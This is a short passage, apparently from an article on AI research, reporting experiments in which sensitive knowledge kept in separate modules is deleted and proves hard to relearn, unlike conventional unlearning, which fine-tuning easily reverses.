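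Anthropic found a similar difference in experiments on knowledge rather than behavior. It trained models to store each of several sensitive subjects in a separate module, then deleted modules and tried to restore the missing knowledge with a little fine-tuning. Teaching a model the deleted knowledge again was about as hard as teaching it knowledge it had never seen. A conventional unlearning technique only suppressed the knowledge, so a little fine-tuning restored it.
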